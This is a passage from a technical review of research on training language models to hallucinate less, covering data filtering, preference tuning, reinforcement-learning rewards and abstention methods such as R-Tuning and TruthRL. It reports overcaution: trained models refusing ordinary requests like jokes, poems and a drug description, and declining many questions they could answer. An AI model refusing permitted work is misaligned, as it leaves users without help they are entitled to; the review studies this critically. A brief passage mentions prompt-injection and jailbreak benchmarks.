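| None, original model | 63.1 | 29.6% | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia text | 10.1 | 54.9% | 26.9% |
| Own text, random claims kept | 12.5 | 53.4% | 28.5% |
| Own text, claims supported by Wikipedia | 11.2 | 69.5% | 27.6% |
| Own text, claims accepted by the probe | 10.5 | 76.6% | 29.3% |

Training on randomly chosen claims raised accuracy by 24 points, so much of the improvement comes from training on shorter text that includes refusals. Choosing claims with the probe added another 23 points at a similar length and refusal rate. It also increased correct claims per biography from about 6.7 to 8.0 and reduced incorrect ones from 5.8 to 2.5. This is good evidence that the choice of claims matters, apart from the effects of length and refusals.

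The probe accepted more false claims than the Wikipedia check did, yet training on the claims it accepted produced the more accurate model. Part of the reason may be vagueness, since claims that only the probe accepted tended to contain less detail than claims that only the Wikipedia check accepted. A model trained on vaguer claims might write that a player moved "in the 1980s", which avoids giving a wrong year without recalling the right one.

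The probe's advantage over the Wikipedia check was generally largest for rare subjects. For Mistral's biographies, it was 19 points for the rarest quarter of people and 6.5 points for the most frequently mentioned quarter. These gains are larger on average than the 7-point difference in the table above, so the pattern is more informative than the exact sizes. Facts about rare subjects include both half-known and Unknown ones, and the experiment didn't separate them.

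### Changing only the share of known claims

The comparison between Recall Rewrite and ordinary fine-tuning changes several things at once, including the number of refusals in the training data. Becker and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals in every training set. They changed only which fact-dependent claims the answers contained, making 100%, 50% or none of them known to the base model. The claims per answer work out as follows:

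| Known claims in training | Biographies refused | Right per biography | Wrong per biography | WildHalu refused | Right per description | Wrong per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 9.4 | 8.7 | 97 | 13.4 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 13 | 8.8 | 13.4 | 45 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| 0% | 4 | 7.4 | 11.6 | 22 | 9.3 | 2.5 |

After training on 302 refusals and other examples containing only claims it already knew, the model declined to write 214 biographies. It declined only 13 when the refusals were the same but half the claims in the other examples were unknown to it. The refusals apparently have little effect if the rest of the data trains the model to state unfamiliar facts. This supports the view that unknown claims in ordinary instruction data cause unfounded answers.

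The evidence about errors within answers is weaker. Training responses that contained only unknown claims were shorter, averaging 12.6 claims instead of 16.5, which probably explains why wrong claims did not rise steadily. In WildHalu, the models trained on 100% and 0% known claims made almost the same number of wrong claims per description but differed in the number of correct ones. The three models also answered about different subjects, and the published totals can't be used to compare them on the same subjects.

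### Refusing invented concepts and ordinary questions

Becker and colleagues also tested refusals on UnknownBench, which mixes answerable questions with questions that have no valid answer. Its three parts use false premises (FalseQA), invented concepts (NEC) and real questions with some nouns replaced by invented ones (RefuNQ). These tests show whether a model avoids making up answers to unanswerable questions, but not whether it gives the right year for a real event.

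The paper reports what share of unanswerable questions each model refused and what share of its refusals were correct. Since the two kinds of question are equally common, these figures also give the share of answerable questions it refused:

| Test | Unanswerable refused, ordinary | Unanswerable refused, Recall Rewrite | Answerable refused, ordinary | Answerable refused, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
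| FalseQA | 56.6% | 64.1% | 11.5% | 22.5% |
| NEC | 43.9% | 66.3% | 11.7% | 26.6% |
| RefuNQ | 50.7% | 79.1% | 24.2% | 47.3% |

Recall Rewrite roughly doubled false refusals on all three tests. On FalseQA, false refusals rose more than correct refusals, and overall accuracy fell from 72.6% to 70.8%. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points on NEC and 2.6 points on RefuNQ.

Some of the false refusals come from mistakes in the rewriting. GPT-5-mini turned 302 training responses into refusals, including seven from which the recall test had removed nothing. One of the seven answered a simple logic puzzle: if all pizzas are food and I have eaten no food today, have I eaten any pizza? About a third of the 302 refusals replaced responses containing code. In a test of instruction following, the trained model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. It also refused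 to describe the blood-thinning drug Lovenox, about which the ordinary model had made 21 claims, all correct.

Training on fewer refusals reduces this problem, but it also reduces the main gain. With 100 refusals instead of 302 and the same recall test, the model declined 66 biographies, and only 43.9% of its claims were supported. The biographies it wrote averaged about 6.9 right claims and 8.8 wrong ones. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the filter still cut wrong claims, but it also cut right ones.

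### Developers' training recipes

Developers now routinely fine-tune models for factual accuracy after pre-training, according to *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, which cites Meta's Llama 3 as one example. A larger training set alone does not seem to be enough to improve accuracy. Becker and colleagues also fine-tuned the Qwen 3 base model on Tülu 3, an open collection of instruction data much larger than Open Assistant. Of the biography claims this model made, 34.4% were supported, compared with 36.0% for the model trained on Open Assistant. On WildHalu, the Tülu 3 model did slightly better, at 79.1% compared with 76.6%. The two datasets also differ in content, so these results do not isolate the effect of size.

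OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, has public checkpoints (saved versions) taken after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. Between the first and last of these checkpoints, the share of supported claims rose from 30.7% to 51.8% in biographies but barely changed on WildHalu, from 77.9% to 78.5%.

| OLMo 3 version | Biographies refused | Right per biography | Wrong per biography | WildHalu refused | Right per description | Wrong per description |
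|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 9.4 | 21.3 | 7 | 14.1 | 4.0 |
| After preference tuning | 200 | 17.4 | 20.7 | 25 | 15.9 | 4.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 229 | 17.9 | 16.7 | 29 | 15.4 | 4.2 |

The final version refused 229 biographies, so much of the improvement may again come from avoiding obscure people. On WildHalu, where it still answered most questions, it made about as many wrong claims per description as before. If the later training had generally reduced wrong details, the WildHalu results should have improved too. The biography result is therefore poor evidence that the training reduces subtle errors. Measuring how much of the improvement comes from refusals would require comparing the versions on the same people.

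When Becker and colleagues applied Recall Rewrite to the OLMo 3 base model, 82.7% of its WildHalu claims were supported, compared with 77.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Wrong claims fell from about 4.5 to 3.1 per description, and correct ones fell from 15.9 to 14.6. The Qwen 3 result was similar, so the effect isn't limited to one base model. Becker and colleagues did not test whether the effect would persist after further preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

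Rewriting the Open Assistant data cost about $44 in GPT-5-mini fees. At the same rate, a million examples would cost about $12,700, plus the computing needed to question the base model. Becker and colleagues consider the procedure too demanding for large datasets without a more efficient way to estimate what the model knows. A developer would also have to repeat the questioning for each new base model, since one model may know a claim that another doesn't.

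### Curating the pre-training data

Filtering instruction data can't supply a fact that the base model failed to learn, but changes to pre-training could in principle do so, or make a weakly learned fact easier to recall. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) proposes using an existing, already fine-tuned model to improve the pre-training of the next one. For each passage of a document, the new model writes several possible continuations, and the existing model writes an improved version of the original continuation. The existing model then judges these and the original for factual accuracy, safety and quality, and reinforcement learning favours the better ones. The method therefore depends on the existing model to detect subtle errors, such as a wrong date in otherwise fluent text.

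*PretrainRL* (2026) more directly targets facts that the model confuses with better-known ones. It attributes factual hallucinations to pre-training text in which some facts appear far more often than others. The method identifies common answers that the model favours for a given type of question, then uses preference tuning to make them less likely where they are wrong, so that the model can learn the rarer correct answer. For the capital of Toledo District, for instance, this would mean lowering the probability of Belmopan and raising that of Punta Gorda.

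The researchers report significantly fewer factual hallucinations on three public benchmarks. If the improvement comes from replacing common wrong answers with rare right ones, the method makes a kind of correction that filtering instruction data mostly doesn't. But it chooses the common answers separately for each category of question, so it needs meaningful category labels, which ordinary web text lacks.

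## Factuality training tested on material it was not trained on

Researchers can test a retrained model on a new topic, such as companies after training on biographies, or in a new format, such as one-line questions after training on long answers. They can also test it for a subtler kind of error, such as a wrong year after training that mostly removed invented careers. Success on a new topic doesn't imply success on subtler errors, so the value of a result depends on which of these changes the experiment tested.

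*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian et al., 2023) had a model write several responses to each request, checked their claims automatically and used preference tuning to favour the more accurate responses. It tested the model mainly on the kinds of request used in training. *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (Jones et al., 2023) trained models on an artificial retrieval task and found that they hallucinated less on realistic summarisation tasks. The topic and format were new, but the models were given the relevant facts, so the result concerns faithfulness to a source rather than facts a model only half knows. Neither of these early studies counted subtle errors separately.

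### From biographies to other questions

In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two chat models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), only on biographies of famous people. Each model wrote several biographies of each person. FActScore, a program that checks claims against a reference source, measured the share of correct claims in each biography. The researchers then paired more accurate biographies with less accurate ones, which produced about 2,750 pairs for each model.

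They compared five preference-tuning methods: DPO, RSO, IPO, KTO and CPO. DPO (direct preference optimisation), on which RSO and CPO build, minimises

−log σ(β × (gain for the better response − gain for the worse response))

A response's gain is log(*P*/*P*₀), where *P* is its probability under the model in training and *P*₀ its probability under a frozen copy of the original. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model moves from the original. The formula contains only the probabilities of whole responses. A biography with 90% of its claims right counts as better than one with 80% right, but it may still give the wrong year for a footballer's transfer, and training can make that wrong year more likely too.

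The researchers tested the models on 44 other biographies and on three kinds of unfamiliar material. FAVA has 100 requests for answers in the same long format on new topics, such as an explanation of the company Hypermarcas. KUQA has 946 short questions, such as which languages Mila Kunis spoke as a child. FPQA has 986 questions with a false premise, such as why Albert Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics. He received the 1921 prize, so the model has to detect a wrong year in a question about a real event.

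The results below are averages over the five methods. They show the percentage of correct claims for biographies and FAVA, and the percentage of correct responses for the other tests.

| Model | Biographies | FAVA | False premises | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 82.1 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama 2, trained on biographies | 86.5 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3, original | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 |
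| Llama 3, trained on biographies | 88.4 | 70.4 | 63.0 | 67.7 |

The training made biographies more accurate. With DPO, Llama 3's wrong claims per biography fell from 5.4 to 3.2, while its correct claims rose from 33.9 to 35.8. But on FAVA, wrong claims fell only from 12.0 to 10.8, a 10% reduction compared with 41% for biographies. On short questions, accuracy fell under every method for both models. Learning to write more accurate biographies therefore didn't help the models answer questions about individual facts.

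Yuan and colleagues conclude that factuality training raises accuracy on unfamiliar material only minimally or lowers it. Most of their results fit this, but Llama 2 gained between 12 and 21 points on the false-premise test. They report a largest drop of 8.47 points, which matches the average drop across all four tests for Llama 3 trained with RSO. On the false-premise test alone, that model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 47.3%.

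### Too little change, or the wrong change

The researchers considered two explanations. One is under-alignment, where training is so superficial that the model behaves as before on other requests. The other is over-alignment, where the model learns something irrelevant from the biographies, such as a habit of praising Einstein's insights without saying what they were.

To separate the two possible causes, the researchers measured token shifts in Llama 2. A token is a word or piece of a word. For each token in the tuned model's response, they gave the original model the same preceding text and compared how highly the two models ranked that token. If the tuned model ranks 1986 first as the year of a transfer and the original model ranks it third, the token has shifted by two places. Shifted tokens were about three times as frequent in biographies as in FAVA responses, so the researchers concluded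 that under-alignment was the main cause.

Under-alignment explains why accuracy on FAVA hardly moved, but not why it fell elsewhere. The model dropped from 83% to 47% on false premises, so its behaviour clearly changed. The researchers also found that accuracy on short questions fell sharply as the number of biography pairs grew, while accuracy on biographies and FAVA soon levelled off. If the only problem were too little training, more pairs should have helped. Under-alignment probably explains the results for long answers on new topics, but something closer to over-alignment seems likely for the new formats.

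### Practice on single claims

Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy, APEFT (Atomic Preference Enhanced Factuality Tuning), that adds feedback on atomic claims. ChatGPT splits the biographies into claims, and the model being trained judges each one true or false several times. A claim is "known" if every verdict is right, "unknown" if every verdict is wrong and "potentially known" if the verdicts are mixed. APEFT adds about 2,000 preference pairs, each with a right and a wrong verdict on a potentially known claim.

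These claims roughly correspond to the MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown levels, but the test is looser. A model that picks true or false at random has a 99.8% chance of giving mixed verdicts in ten attempts, so the group probably includes claims the model has no information about.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the claims in the training data with trivia questions about famous people that the model might already be able to answer. The table gives the change from the original model in percentage points, again averaged over the five methods.

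| Training | Biographies | FAVA | False premises | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, biographies only | +4.4 | +2.1 | +14.5 | −3.4 |
| Llama 2, with atomic claims | +5.8 | +4.5 | +12.9 | +0.1 |
| Llama 2, with trivia questions | +5.0 | +3.0 | +0.1 | +3.7 |
| Llama 3, biographies only | +2.0 | +1.3 | −19.9 | −6.6 |
| Llama 3, with atomic claims | +1.4 | −1.4 | +1.8 | +2.3 |
| Llama 3, with trivia questions | +2.3 | −0.5 | −28.1 | +5.9 |

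Training on atomic claims reversed Llama 3's losses on false premises and short questions. But its average over the four tests was only one point above the original model's, so for Llama 3, APEFT mostly undid the losses from the biography training. Llama 2's average rose about 5.8 points above the original's. The paper's 2024 version reports an average improvement of 3.45%, which is close to the mean of these two gains. That version also prints some sets of figures twice under different training conditions, probably by mistake, so small differences deserve little weight.

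Training on the trivia questions gave the largest gains on KUQA, raising accuracy above the original model's under every method. This agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that practice on half-known facts improves answers to other half-known questions. But KUQA also asks about well-known people, so some of the same people may have appeared in both training and test. The training also didn't improve the models' ability to notice false premises. None of these tests counted subtle errors separately, although the Einstein question shows that some false premises depend on a small detail.

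### Short questions with one right answer

In *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained on short questions and reported much wider gains. Their method, PKUE, uses FactualBench, a set of 181,176 Chinese questions that GPT-4 wrote from Baidu's online encyclopedia, covering 21 fields. One question is when the first microwave quantum amplifier was made. The right answer is 1954, and the supplied wrong answers are 1958, 1960 and 1962.

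An earlier version of the paper, *Self-Memory Alignment*, describes the data and the training. The researchers used only encyclopedia entries with at least half a million views. They rated about 86% of a sample of 1,000 questions as high quality. For testing, they drew 3,462 questions from entries not used for training and corrected the faulty questions. Fourteen models from 2024 or earlier scored between 39.1% (Llama 3 8B) and 75.6% (DeepSeek-V2). GPT-4 scored 65.7%.

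During training, the model answers each question several times, with settings that make its answers vary. A second model compares each answer with the reference. DPO then trains the first model to prefer its right answers to its wrong ones.

PKUE trains only on questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, because each training pair needs one right and one wrong answer. The number of possible pairs varies, so the researchers cap it for each question. With eight attempts, four right and four wrong answers would give 16 possible pairs, while one right and seven wrong would give seven. In a trial with the Baichuan 1 model, at least one of eight varied attempts was right much more often than a single attempt at ordinary settings.

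*Self-Memory Alignment* reports improvements on FactualBench and all six other benchmarks for models from the Qwen and Baichuan families. It reports average gains of four and nine times, apparently relative to earlier methods such as FLAME. These ratios don't show how large the gains are, since nine times a 0.3-point improvement would be only 2.7 points. The published version also claims gains on general tasks and in another language. The benchmarks therefore covered new topics and formats, but they score answers as right or wrong and don't count subtle errors separately.

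The FactualBench result is still relevant to half-known facts. The models evaded only about 1% of the questions, and the scoring counted evasions as wrong, so higher accuracy must come from more correct answers. The main limitation is that FactualBench uses popular encyclopedia entries. Kalai and Vempala expect errors especially on facts that the training text states only once, and FactualBench excludes most of these by design.

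The PKUE and APEFT papers give different explanations for why training on biographies transfers weakly. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to feedback on whole paragraphs. Zhang and colleagues add that scores such as FActScore mix accuracy with length, and that automatic checkers misjudge claims about people with ambiguous names. Both explanations support training on single facts with clear answers.

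The trivia experiment supports that view for short questions, but the training hardly changed the accuracy of long answers. PKUE may do better because it uses up to 177,714 training questions instead of about 2,000. Testing this explanation would require comparing the methods on the same models with equal amounts of data.

### Rewards for true claims in long answers

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models that reason step by step before answering. Such models usually learn to reason by working on mathematics and code. On six tests of long answers, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had hallucination rates 10 and 13 percentage points higher than comparable models that had not been trained to reason.

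A reward for the share of correct claims alone led to very short answers, because one safe claim is easier to get right than fifty. Adding a reward for detail led to irrelevant answers. When asked about Leon Wildes, a model called him an immigration attorney and went on to list correct facts about immigration law. The final reward therefore has three parts:

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*B*

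*F* is the number of correct claims and *T* is the total number of claims. *B* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ weight the second and third parts.

Even under this reward, omitting an error raises the score more than the further step of correcting it. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, four of them wrong, and λ is 0.1 (a value chosen for illustration). Without *B*, the reward is 1.05 for this answer, 1.22 if the model omits the four wrong claims, and 1.26 if it corrects them, so omission alone achieves about 85% of the possible gain.

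Averaged over the six tests, the trained model's hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points and its answers contained 23% more correct claims. For example, a model that used to make 20 correct and 20 wrong claims per answer would now make about 25 correct and 9 wrong. This is a better result than for most of the knowledge-aligned data described earlier, which reduced wrong claims without adding correct ones. However, the additional correct claims may be easy facts that the model used to leave out rather than corrections of facts it half knew.

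The tests covered new topics in the same long format. One of them, LongFact, was close to the training material because the researchers had modeled their training prompts on other LongFact questions. They also used VeriScore for both the reward and the final test, with a faster implementation during training. Chen and colleagues regard this difference as partial evidence that the model had not simply adapted to one checker. But if both versions miss small errors, such as wrong years, the final test would not catch the ones the reward missed. The experiment did not count subtle errors separately.

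*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) replaces the graded reward with a binary one, given only if a check against retrieved documents finds the answer correct. This could matter for subtle errors. If an otherwise correct answer with 20 claims gets one year wrong, the graded reward, *F*/(*T* + 1), falls only from 0.95 to 0.90, but the answer loses the entire binary reward if the check detects the error.

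A binary reward also gives the model little to learn from when almost every answer contains an error. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 36% of answers with 20 claims are entirely correct. If the chance is 20%, only about 1% are.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports that the binary reward worked better than SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with VeriScore. The trained models made fewer errors in long answers. On short questions, the new format, they abstained when uncertain, so some of the improvement there came from declining to answer. The reported measures do not separate wrong details from fabrications.

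Other methods differ in what they reward. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) scores each sentence of the model's reasoning against evidence, as well as the final answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist of facts the base model has already stated correctly, which avoids searching for documents during training. This encourages the model to state more of the facts it already gets right, but gives it little incentive to correct a year it always gets wrong. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which aims to match long answers to the model's confidence, uses the VeriScore reward and the binary reward as baselines. None of the three targets subtle errors separately from other errors.

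*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) uses supervised fine-tuning. It penalizes a risky word in a training response by lowering the word's probability, but only if the word would remain the model's first choice. Suppose a model gives the year 1987 a probability of 0.8 and 1986 a probability of 0.1. If the penalty set by the risk score would lower 1987 to 0.6 and raise 1986 to 0.2, PRISM applies it. If it would lower 1987 to 0.2 and raise 1986 to 0.4, PRISM applies no penalty, because 1986 would overtake 1987.

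The method can therefore make a model less certain of a wrong year, but it avoids replacing the year. Xu and colleagues report better factual scores than with ordinary fine-tuning. But their question-answering tests supply five retrieved passages with every question, so the scores partly measure how well the model uses those passages and can't isolate the knowledge stored in the model. They did not count subtle errors separately.

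### Automated researchers and two kinds of hallucination test

In August 2026 Anthropic published the most extensive of these tests of generalisation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes per attempt and received its benchmark scores. They continued for up to 48 hours or until progress stopped. Two of the ten kinds are relevant here:

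| | Hallucination | Concealing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Making claims that a supplied source does not support | Answering confidently instead of signalling what the model doesn't know |
| Model trained | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters |
| Benchmarks optimised | RAGTruth, two sets from LLM-AggreFact, and multi-turn versions of both benchmarks | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, calibration of stated confidence, AbstentionBench |
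| Held-out benchmark | SummEdits | Uncertainty on SciQ science questions |
| Gap closed on optimised benchmarks | 40% | 39% |
| Larger model | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Phi-4, 14 billion parameters |

The fraction of the gap closed on a benchmark is (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline). On RAGTruth, the original model scored 0.577, so closing 40% of the gap would raise its score to 0.746. The overall figure is the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. The agents could not raise their score by making the model refuse everything, because the scoring also checked whether answers were useful.

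The agents never saw the held-out benchmarks. For all ten behaviours, the method that led on the optimised benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out one. The researchers then chose the leading method with the best held-out result and applied it to the larger model, where the gain persisted. Choosing a method by its held-out result may make its held-out gain look somewhat larger than it is, but doesn't affect the comparison across the ten behaviours. The 40% and 39% figures are the best of 200 and 188 attempts, so chance has probably inflated them.

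Finally, the researchers ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model generates conversations to provoke the unwanted behaviour and a judge model rates the worst response from 1 to 10. The conversations lasted one, three or five turns. The trained models, including the larger ones, did better than the originals on almost every combination of behaviour and conversation length. The hallucination audit used different scenarios and a different format from the benchmarks.

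But "hallucination" in this study covers only unfaithfulness to a supplied source. If the source dates a 1986 event to 1987, a model that repeats 1987 is faithful to it. The results therefore provide no evidence that training corrected facts stored in the model. Jones and colleagues had shown the same kind of transfer on a smaller scale.

SummEdits comes closer than the other tests to measuring subtle errors. The model has to judge whether a summary agrees with its source, and the inconsistent summaries contain small edits. A better score means the model has become better at recognising small discrepancies when it has the source. It doesn't show that the model makes fewer of them in its own writing, and the study did not count subtle errors separately there.

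The tests of concealed uncertainty concern what the model knows, but a model can score better without knowing more. If it gets 60% of its answers right while claiming 95% confidence, it can remove the 35-point difference by claiming 60% confidence, without changing any answers. The held-out science questions extended the test to a new field of knowledge, but the scores measured uncertainty, not how far off the wrong answers were.

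The method chosen for hallucination also lowered accuracy on a test of instruction following by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points. This drop passed the researchers' check, which rejected only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, depending on the sample.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also examined whether the variety of benchmarks mattered. When the agents optimised for a single prompt injection benchmark (prompt injection means hiding instructions in the text a model processes), they closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two related benchmarks the same method changed the gap by −11.9% and 2.0%, but it closed 69.4% on a third. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model into harmful answers), three teams each optimised for a different benchmark. Their winning methods produced almost no average improvement on the benchmarks the teams had not seen.

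The researchers did not repeat this experiment for hallucination or concealed uncertainty, but its result is still a reason to doubt factuality training that relies on one checker and one kind of request, as Yuan and colleagues' biography training did.

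## Training models to say they do not know

Some developers train models to abstain, which works well on questions nobody could answer, such as how long an invented animal lives. Half-known facts are harder, because the model has an answer that is sometimes right. Suppose a model gets the year of a footballer's transfer right in 40% of attempts. Useful training would make it withhold that year or mark it as doubtful, but still state plainly the years it gets right 90% of the time.

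### Sure and unsure answers

The best-known early method is R-Tuning. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a base model answer each training question once, then sorted the questions into a "certain" set if the answer matched the reference and an "uncertain" set if it did not. They fine-tuned the model on both sets with the correct answers, adding "I am sure" to the certain examples and "I am unsure" to the others. In a variant, R-Tuning-R, they replaced the answer to each uncertain question with a phrase such as "It is not known".

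A single attempt is a crude test of half-known facts. The transfer year has a 40% chance of landing in the certain set and a 60% chance of landing in the uncertain one. A second variant, R-Tuning-U, samples ten answers and measures how much they vary:

*u* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of the ten answers that give a particular year. If the model gives 1986 four times and 1987 six times, *u* is 0.67. Ten different years give a *u* of 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0 even if they are all wrong, so a confident error counts as certain. The researchers put the half of the questions with the highest *u* into the uncertain set.

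Zhang and colleagues report accuracy and coverage for R-Tuning-R, which together give the number of right answers it lost. The figures below are per 1,000 questions, for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions. "Familiar" questions are of the same types as the training data (for instance, where a person was born), and "new" questions are of other types.

| Model | Familiar: right | Wrong | Declined | New: right | Wrong | Declined |
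|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 415 | 585 | 0 | 345 | 655 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 665 | 335 | 0 | 418 | 582 | 0 |
| R-Tuning-R | 383 | 57 | 560 | 230 | 72 | 698 |

On the familiar types, R-Tuning-R chose well which questions to decline when judged against the original model, which got only about 12% of the 560 declined questions right. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is much less favourable. The ordinarily fine-tuned model got 665 questions right, and at most 440 of those can be among the questions that R-Tuning-R answered. The ordinarily fine-tuned model therefore got at least 225 of the 560 declined questions right, or 40%.

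The researchers had sorted the questions by what the base model could answer before any fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning then enabled it to answer many more of them. Some of the 225 may be facts the model partly knew, and others may be lucky guesses at a common answer. Either way, R-Tuning-R made the model decline many more questions than the ones it clearly could not answer, and this suppressed many correct answers.

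### Does refusing carry over to new tasks?

Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that transfers between tasks. The ParaRel results partly support this. On new types of question, 24% of R-Tuning-R's answers were wrong, compared with 58% for ordinary fine-tuning. On familiar types, 13% of R-Tuning-R's answers were wrong.

The researchers also scored how well the main version's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. On new types of question, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 77.3 with R-Tuning and 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning, but the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6 with R-Tuning and 78.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. On familiar types, the two methods scored almost the same.

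The 13-billion-parameter R-Tuning model refused 96% to 98% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable questions, while the ordinary fine-tuned model refused 2% to 12%. The questions included why mice can catch cats and how long the "Leogoteo", an animal that does not exist, lives. Because these sets contained only unanswerable questions, a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. In a further test, the researchers trained on five tasks and tested on a sixth, HaluEval, where R-Tuning again ranked its answers better. But HaluEval supplies a passage with each question, so it tests reading more than recall.

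### A reward with three outcomes

Reinforcement learning can teach abstention without sorting the questions first. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a reward of

*r* = +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention, −1 for a wrong answer

An answer with probability *p* of being right receives an average reward of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, while abstaining receives 0. Answering therefore gives a higher average reward only if *p* is above 0.5, as under the threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues with *t* = 0.5. For the transfer year, answering receives 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so abstaining gives the higher reward.

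The training method, GRPO, doesn't apply this comparison directly. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose ten attempts at the transfer year produce four right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention. The average reward is −0.1, and the advantages are +1.17 for the right answers, −0.95 for the wrong ones and +0.11 for the abstention. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards the right year and only slightly towards abstaining. The abstention's advantage turns negative if right answers come to outnumber wrong ones. But if training cannot raise accuracy on such questions, abstaining remains the better policy.

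Wei and colleagues also trained a model with a two-outcome reward, +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which serves as a control. Averaged over four sets of questions without supporting documents, the results for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) per 1,000 questions were:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 321 | 531 | 148 | 62.3% |
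| Ordinary SFT | 248 | 752 | 0 | 75.2% |
| R-Tuning | 199 | 335 | 466 | 62.7% |
| Two-outcome RL | 367 | 633 | 0 | 63.3% |
| TruthRL | 310 | 205 | 485 | 39.8% |

Models trained with R-Tuning and TruthRL declined to answer about equally often, but the TruthRL model's answers were much more reliable. The researchers used their own version of R-Tuning, which replaced an answer with "I don't know" only if all 256 attempts at the question had failed, so a question the model rarely got right still kept its answer in the training data.

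TruthRL made 326 fewer errors than the untrained model and gave 11 fewer right answers. It gave 57 fewer right answers than the model trained with two-outcome RL. If the two RL models were equally accurate on the 515 questions TruthRL answered, the two-outcome model got only 57 (12%) of the other 485 right. The 2026 comparison at equal coverage by Zhang, Wang and colleagues is consistent with these results.

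TruthRL therefore seems to train the model to decline mainly questions it would rarely get right. Two in five of the answers it still gives are wrong, and half-known facts probably account for many of these errors. Others may be confident errors, which a model that declines only when unsure would still make.

The paper's best-known result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from a test in which the model could consult up to 50 web pages. Right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6% in that test but fell slightly without the pages, from 40.1% to 38.7%. The extra right answers therefore seem to come from better use of documents rather than better recall.

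### Results by difficulty

Wei and colleagues report separate results for the questions that almost no method answered correctly. TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of them and answered the other 15.5% incorrectly, while two-outcome RL was wrong on nearly all of them. This confirms that TruthRL recognises questions far beyond its ability. The researchers don't report separate results for questions that the model sometimes answers correctly.

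The training record offers some indirect evidence. When a group of answers to one question includes both an abstention and a right answer, the model at least sometimes knows the fact. The share of abstentions in such groups fell as training went on, which suggests that the model learned to answer these questions instead of abstaining. But these were training questions, so the model may simply have learned their answers.

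Right answers also rose more than abstentions on a test of comparisons, such as which of two things is larger. Right answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9% and abstentions from 10.7% to 14.6%, while wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%. Comparisons require reasoning as well as facts, so better recall is only one possible explanation for the improvement.

### The price of a stricter threshold

Developers can make the model more or less cautious by changing the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns *a*, answering pays only when 2*p* − 1 > *a*, or *p* > (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 with three values of *a* and tested it on the CRAG question set with web pages:

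| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays if *p* is above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for declining to answer from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it again to +0.5 reduced wrong answers by another 3.6 points and right answers by another 6.1 points. If the three training runs differed only in this reward, the model would have correctly answered about 63% of the additional questions it declined in the second step. That is what one would expect if its chance of answering each of them correctly was between 50% and 75%.

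The first step mostly affected questions the model was likely to get wrong, and the second affected those it half knew. A developer who wants to remove most errors about half-known facts by having the model abstain therefore has to lose more right answers than wrong ones. This may still be worthwhile in medicine or law, where a wrong answer can do more harm than a missing one.

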